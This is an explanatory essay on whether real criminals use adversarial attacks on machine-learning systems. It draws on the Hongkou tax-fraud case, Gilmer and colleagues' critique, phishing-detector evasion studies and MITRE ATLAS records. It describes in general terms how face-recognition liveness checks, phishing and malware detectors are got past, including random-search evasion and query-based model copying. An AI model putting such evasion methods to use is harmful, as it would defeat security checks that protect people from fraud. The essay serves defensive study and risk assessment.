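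Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan, or about $10,800. The invoices had a total face value of more than 500 million yuan, about $76 million at the time. The press reports give only this face value, and the group's income and the lost tax were presumably much smaller. Later accounts treated the face value as the amount stolen. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, wrote of "losses of over $77 million through an adversarial attack".

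"Adversarial attack" is also a loose description, because nobody optimised anything against the face recogniser. It correctly recognised the face in the video, as the group intended. The failure was in the liveness check and in the decision to trust whatever the phone sent. The attack wasn't physical either, because the phone's camera never recorded the fake face. A more robust recogniser would not have helped. Raff and colleagues suggest asking people to register in person or prove their identity with a cryptographic key.

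### The knocked-over stop sign

The tax fraudsters picked a simple method that worked. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most attackers would do likewise, and that researchers had largely ignored this. One of the five authors was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method. They aimed their criticism at papers that offered defences against small perturbations and justified them as security research. It runs as follows:

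1. An attacker wants a result, such as a crash or an unlocked door. Making a model err is only a way of getting it.
2. If several methods would achieve that result, the attacker will choose one that is cheap and reliable.
3. More than fifty papers on defences assume an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly.
4. In the situations that those papers give as motivation, a real attacker would have easier options that ignore this limit.
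5. A defence against small changes therefore hasn't been shown to make a system more secure, unless its designers can explain why an attacker would accept the limit.

Most of the paper supports the fourth step, and the stop sign is its main example. Designing an adversarial sign takes skill, and the sign may not fool the model in a particular car. Knocking a stop sign over or covering it with a bag takes no knowledge of machine learning and stops every model from detecting it, at any distance and in any light. Stop signs also blow over in storms, so the makers of driverless cars have to plan for missing ones anyway.

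Gilmer and colleagues treat other popular examples in the same way. Adversarial eyeglasses fool only the machine, so someone who also has to get past a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise. A driver who makes a traffic camera misread a licence plate risks sending the ticket to a stranger, who will ask a person to check the photo. A spray that makes the plate unreadable to people too avoids that risk. A hidden command to a smart speaker may be pointless if the speaker confirms the order aloud, because anyone in the room will hear it.

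"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small for people to notice, and found none. It did find attackers who worked under other limits. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer has to keep the advertisement readable but can write the rest of the message from scratch. Both kinds of attack were already common.

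To support the fifth step, they tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break with small perturbations. When the attack could change the background without limit but had to leave the digit alone, the defence failed every time. Drawing random lines across the picture also worked, taking a median of six queries to cause an error. An attacker could even submit unaltered pictures until the model got one wrong. Many defences raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this easier.

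The criticism applies less directly to physical attacks, which mostly use large, visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the stickers Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs were "far from subtle", but they still ask why anyone would go to so much trouble instead of covering the sign with a bag.

### Why an attacker might prefer the stickers

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone discovers it. A road crew will probably put a fallen sign back up within days, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay for months. Lasting longer doesn't help an attacker who only wants to cause one crash right away.

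Stickers can also fool machines without fooling people. A missing stop sign endangers every driver, but a sign that only a computer misreads endangers mainly the cars that depend on that computer. That could suit someone who wants to discredit one manufacturer. A sticker might also help someone hide from a camera without alarming the guard, although the patterns tested so far are mostly too conspicuous. Raff and colleagues note that anyone who sees a strange sticker on a hat will know the wearer is trying to hide. Attackers can also single out machines without using optimisation, as with Nassi and colleagues' phantom stop sign, which was an ordinary picture.

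Scale is a stronger reason, particularly in software. A vandal has to knock down signs one at a time, but a criminal who finds text that gets malware past a detector can add it to thousands of files with almost no effort. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on a related point, and the paper includes his view separately. He argued that the total number of errors a model could make matters less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it on many models. An adversarial pattern can have all three properties, but it may not work on many models. Most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed.

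The remaining defence of this research is that it can be useful without predicting what criminals will do. Researchers can test a model against the worst input they can compute, just as an engineer may load a bridge far beyond normal traffic to find out where it breaks. Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant the limit on small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to more realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that by 2018 the solutions had not done so. Raff and colleagues still consider such work valuable because it helps to show what models have learned. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but it isn't evidence that criminals are about to use the results.

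### When protection is worth its cost

Making a model robust usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it matters how often attackers actually turn up. Raff and colleagues worked this out for a simple case. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Their error rates are then

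normal: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p  robust: 1 − A + z

and the two are equal when z = pA. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, which means an accuracy above 94.05%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, it would allow the robust model to lose about 8.7 points. A bank might well accept that trade. But Raff and colleagues think that for most companies, attacks are too rare and robust models too expensive to train for the trade to be worthwhile. They make an exception for companies whose customers can study the models at home, which made Cylance vulnerable.

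### What attackers do in practice

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This led Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to look for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), they report that they searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

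Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to compare web pages with the sites of well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human analysts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

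Simple tricks can still do harm. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained several hundred pages that had got past the strict threshold of a company's deep-learning detector. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most of the several hundred pages were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of these as suspicious. But the best ones fooled nearly everyone, including people who worked in IT. A phisher has to fool both the detector and the victim, and a perturbation computed only for the detector doesn't help fool the victim.

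In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

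Real systems can also make copying a model difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix machine learning with other rules. The outer layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system combines results from different layers and doesn't respond immediately. An attacker following Papernot and colleagues' steps would therefore struggle to collect clean labels. Papernot and colleagues had suggested spreading the queries over many accounts, which might get past the outer layers but wouldn't reveal which layer made the decision.

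In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide a network intrusion. But it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this and didn't report a new search.

Attackers can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could alter a file at random, keep whichever change helped most and repeat. This is less efficient than following a gradient, but it needs only some measure of how close the file is to passing. Spammers and malware writers do a rough version of this by hand when they keep adjusting their work until it gets through.

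### What the catalogues count

MITRE's ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contained 33 case studies in autumn 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and 42 in early 2026, according to an online summary titled *MITRE ATLAS*. Both totals include security researchers' demonstrations, so neither is a count of crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, classes the Cylance case as an exercise, while the catalogue lists the tax fraud as an incident.

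In December 2025 ATLAS added a case in which attackers used face-swap software and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check of the kind that banks use. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the attackers were employees of iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, working in a test environment. Their method closely resembles the one used in the tax fraud. The case is good evidence that the method works, but little evidence of how often criminals use it.

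ATLAS has begun to make this clearer. Since autumn 2025 it has graded each technique by the evidence for it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in research, and the highest, "realized", means someone has used it in a real incident. MITRE (2026) added a filter for these grades to the website, moved to monthly updates and produced its first rapid report on new incidents. But the grades apply to techniques such as hijacking a camera, so a "realized" grade doesn't show that anyone has committed a crime with an optimised perturbation.

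Raff and colleagues checked a set of supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They left out those that had no independent account or in which people had misused a system by hand. After they added some well-known papers, they had eight cases. Three were academic experiments. Others were disclosures by researchers, a company's accidental leak of its face-recognition data, and Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results. Only one, a tax fraud, was clearly the work of criminals.

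The American government's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines kinds of attack and defence so that people can discuss them consistently. It doesn't try to count incidents. Its real-world examples of fooling a model after training concern face recognition and phishing detection, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*. The clearest evidence, from the tax fraud and Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages, also comes from those two fields.

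### Why missing reports prove little

The less likely an attack is to be reported, the less a lack of reports should reassure anyone. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that criminals are using optimised attacks on some system. If such attacks would lead to a public report 90% of the time, hearing of none should lower your estimate to 9%. If they would lead to a report only 10% of the time, your estimate should fall only to 47%.

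For most systems the true figure is probably nearer the low end. When a malware detector is fooled, it records the file as harmless, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. A company that does discover an attack may prefer to fix the problem quietly. An investigator who recovers the file may not be able to tell whether its author used a gradient, a random search or a lucky guess.

The phishing study has a blind spot of this kind. The company's detector sent a page to analysts only if its confidence was in a middle range. A page optimised well enough to score as clearly harmless would have passed without review, so Apruzzese and colleagues would never have received it. They acknowledge this uncertainty at the end of their talk on the paper, where they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

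Even so, their evidence is stronger than a mere lack of reported attacks. They looked at pages from real criminals and found that crude methods still worked, which gives those criminals little reason to learn harder ones. The lack of reported attacks on public roads is weaker evidence, because such attacks are hard to confirm.

Raff and colleagues expect that as companies fix their easier weaknesses, an optimised attack on the model will eventually become the cheapest option left. They think governments and banks should prepare first, because their attackers have the most money to spend or the most to gain.
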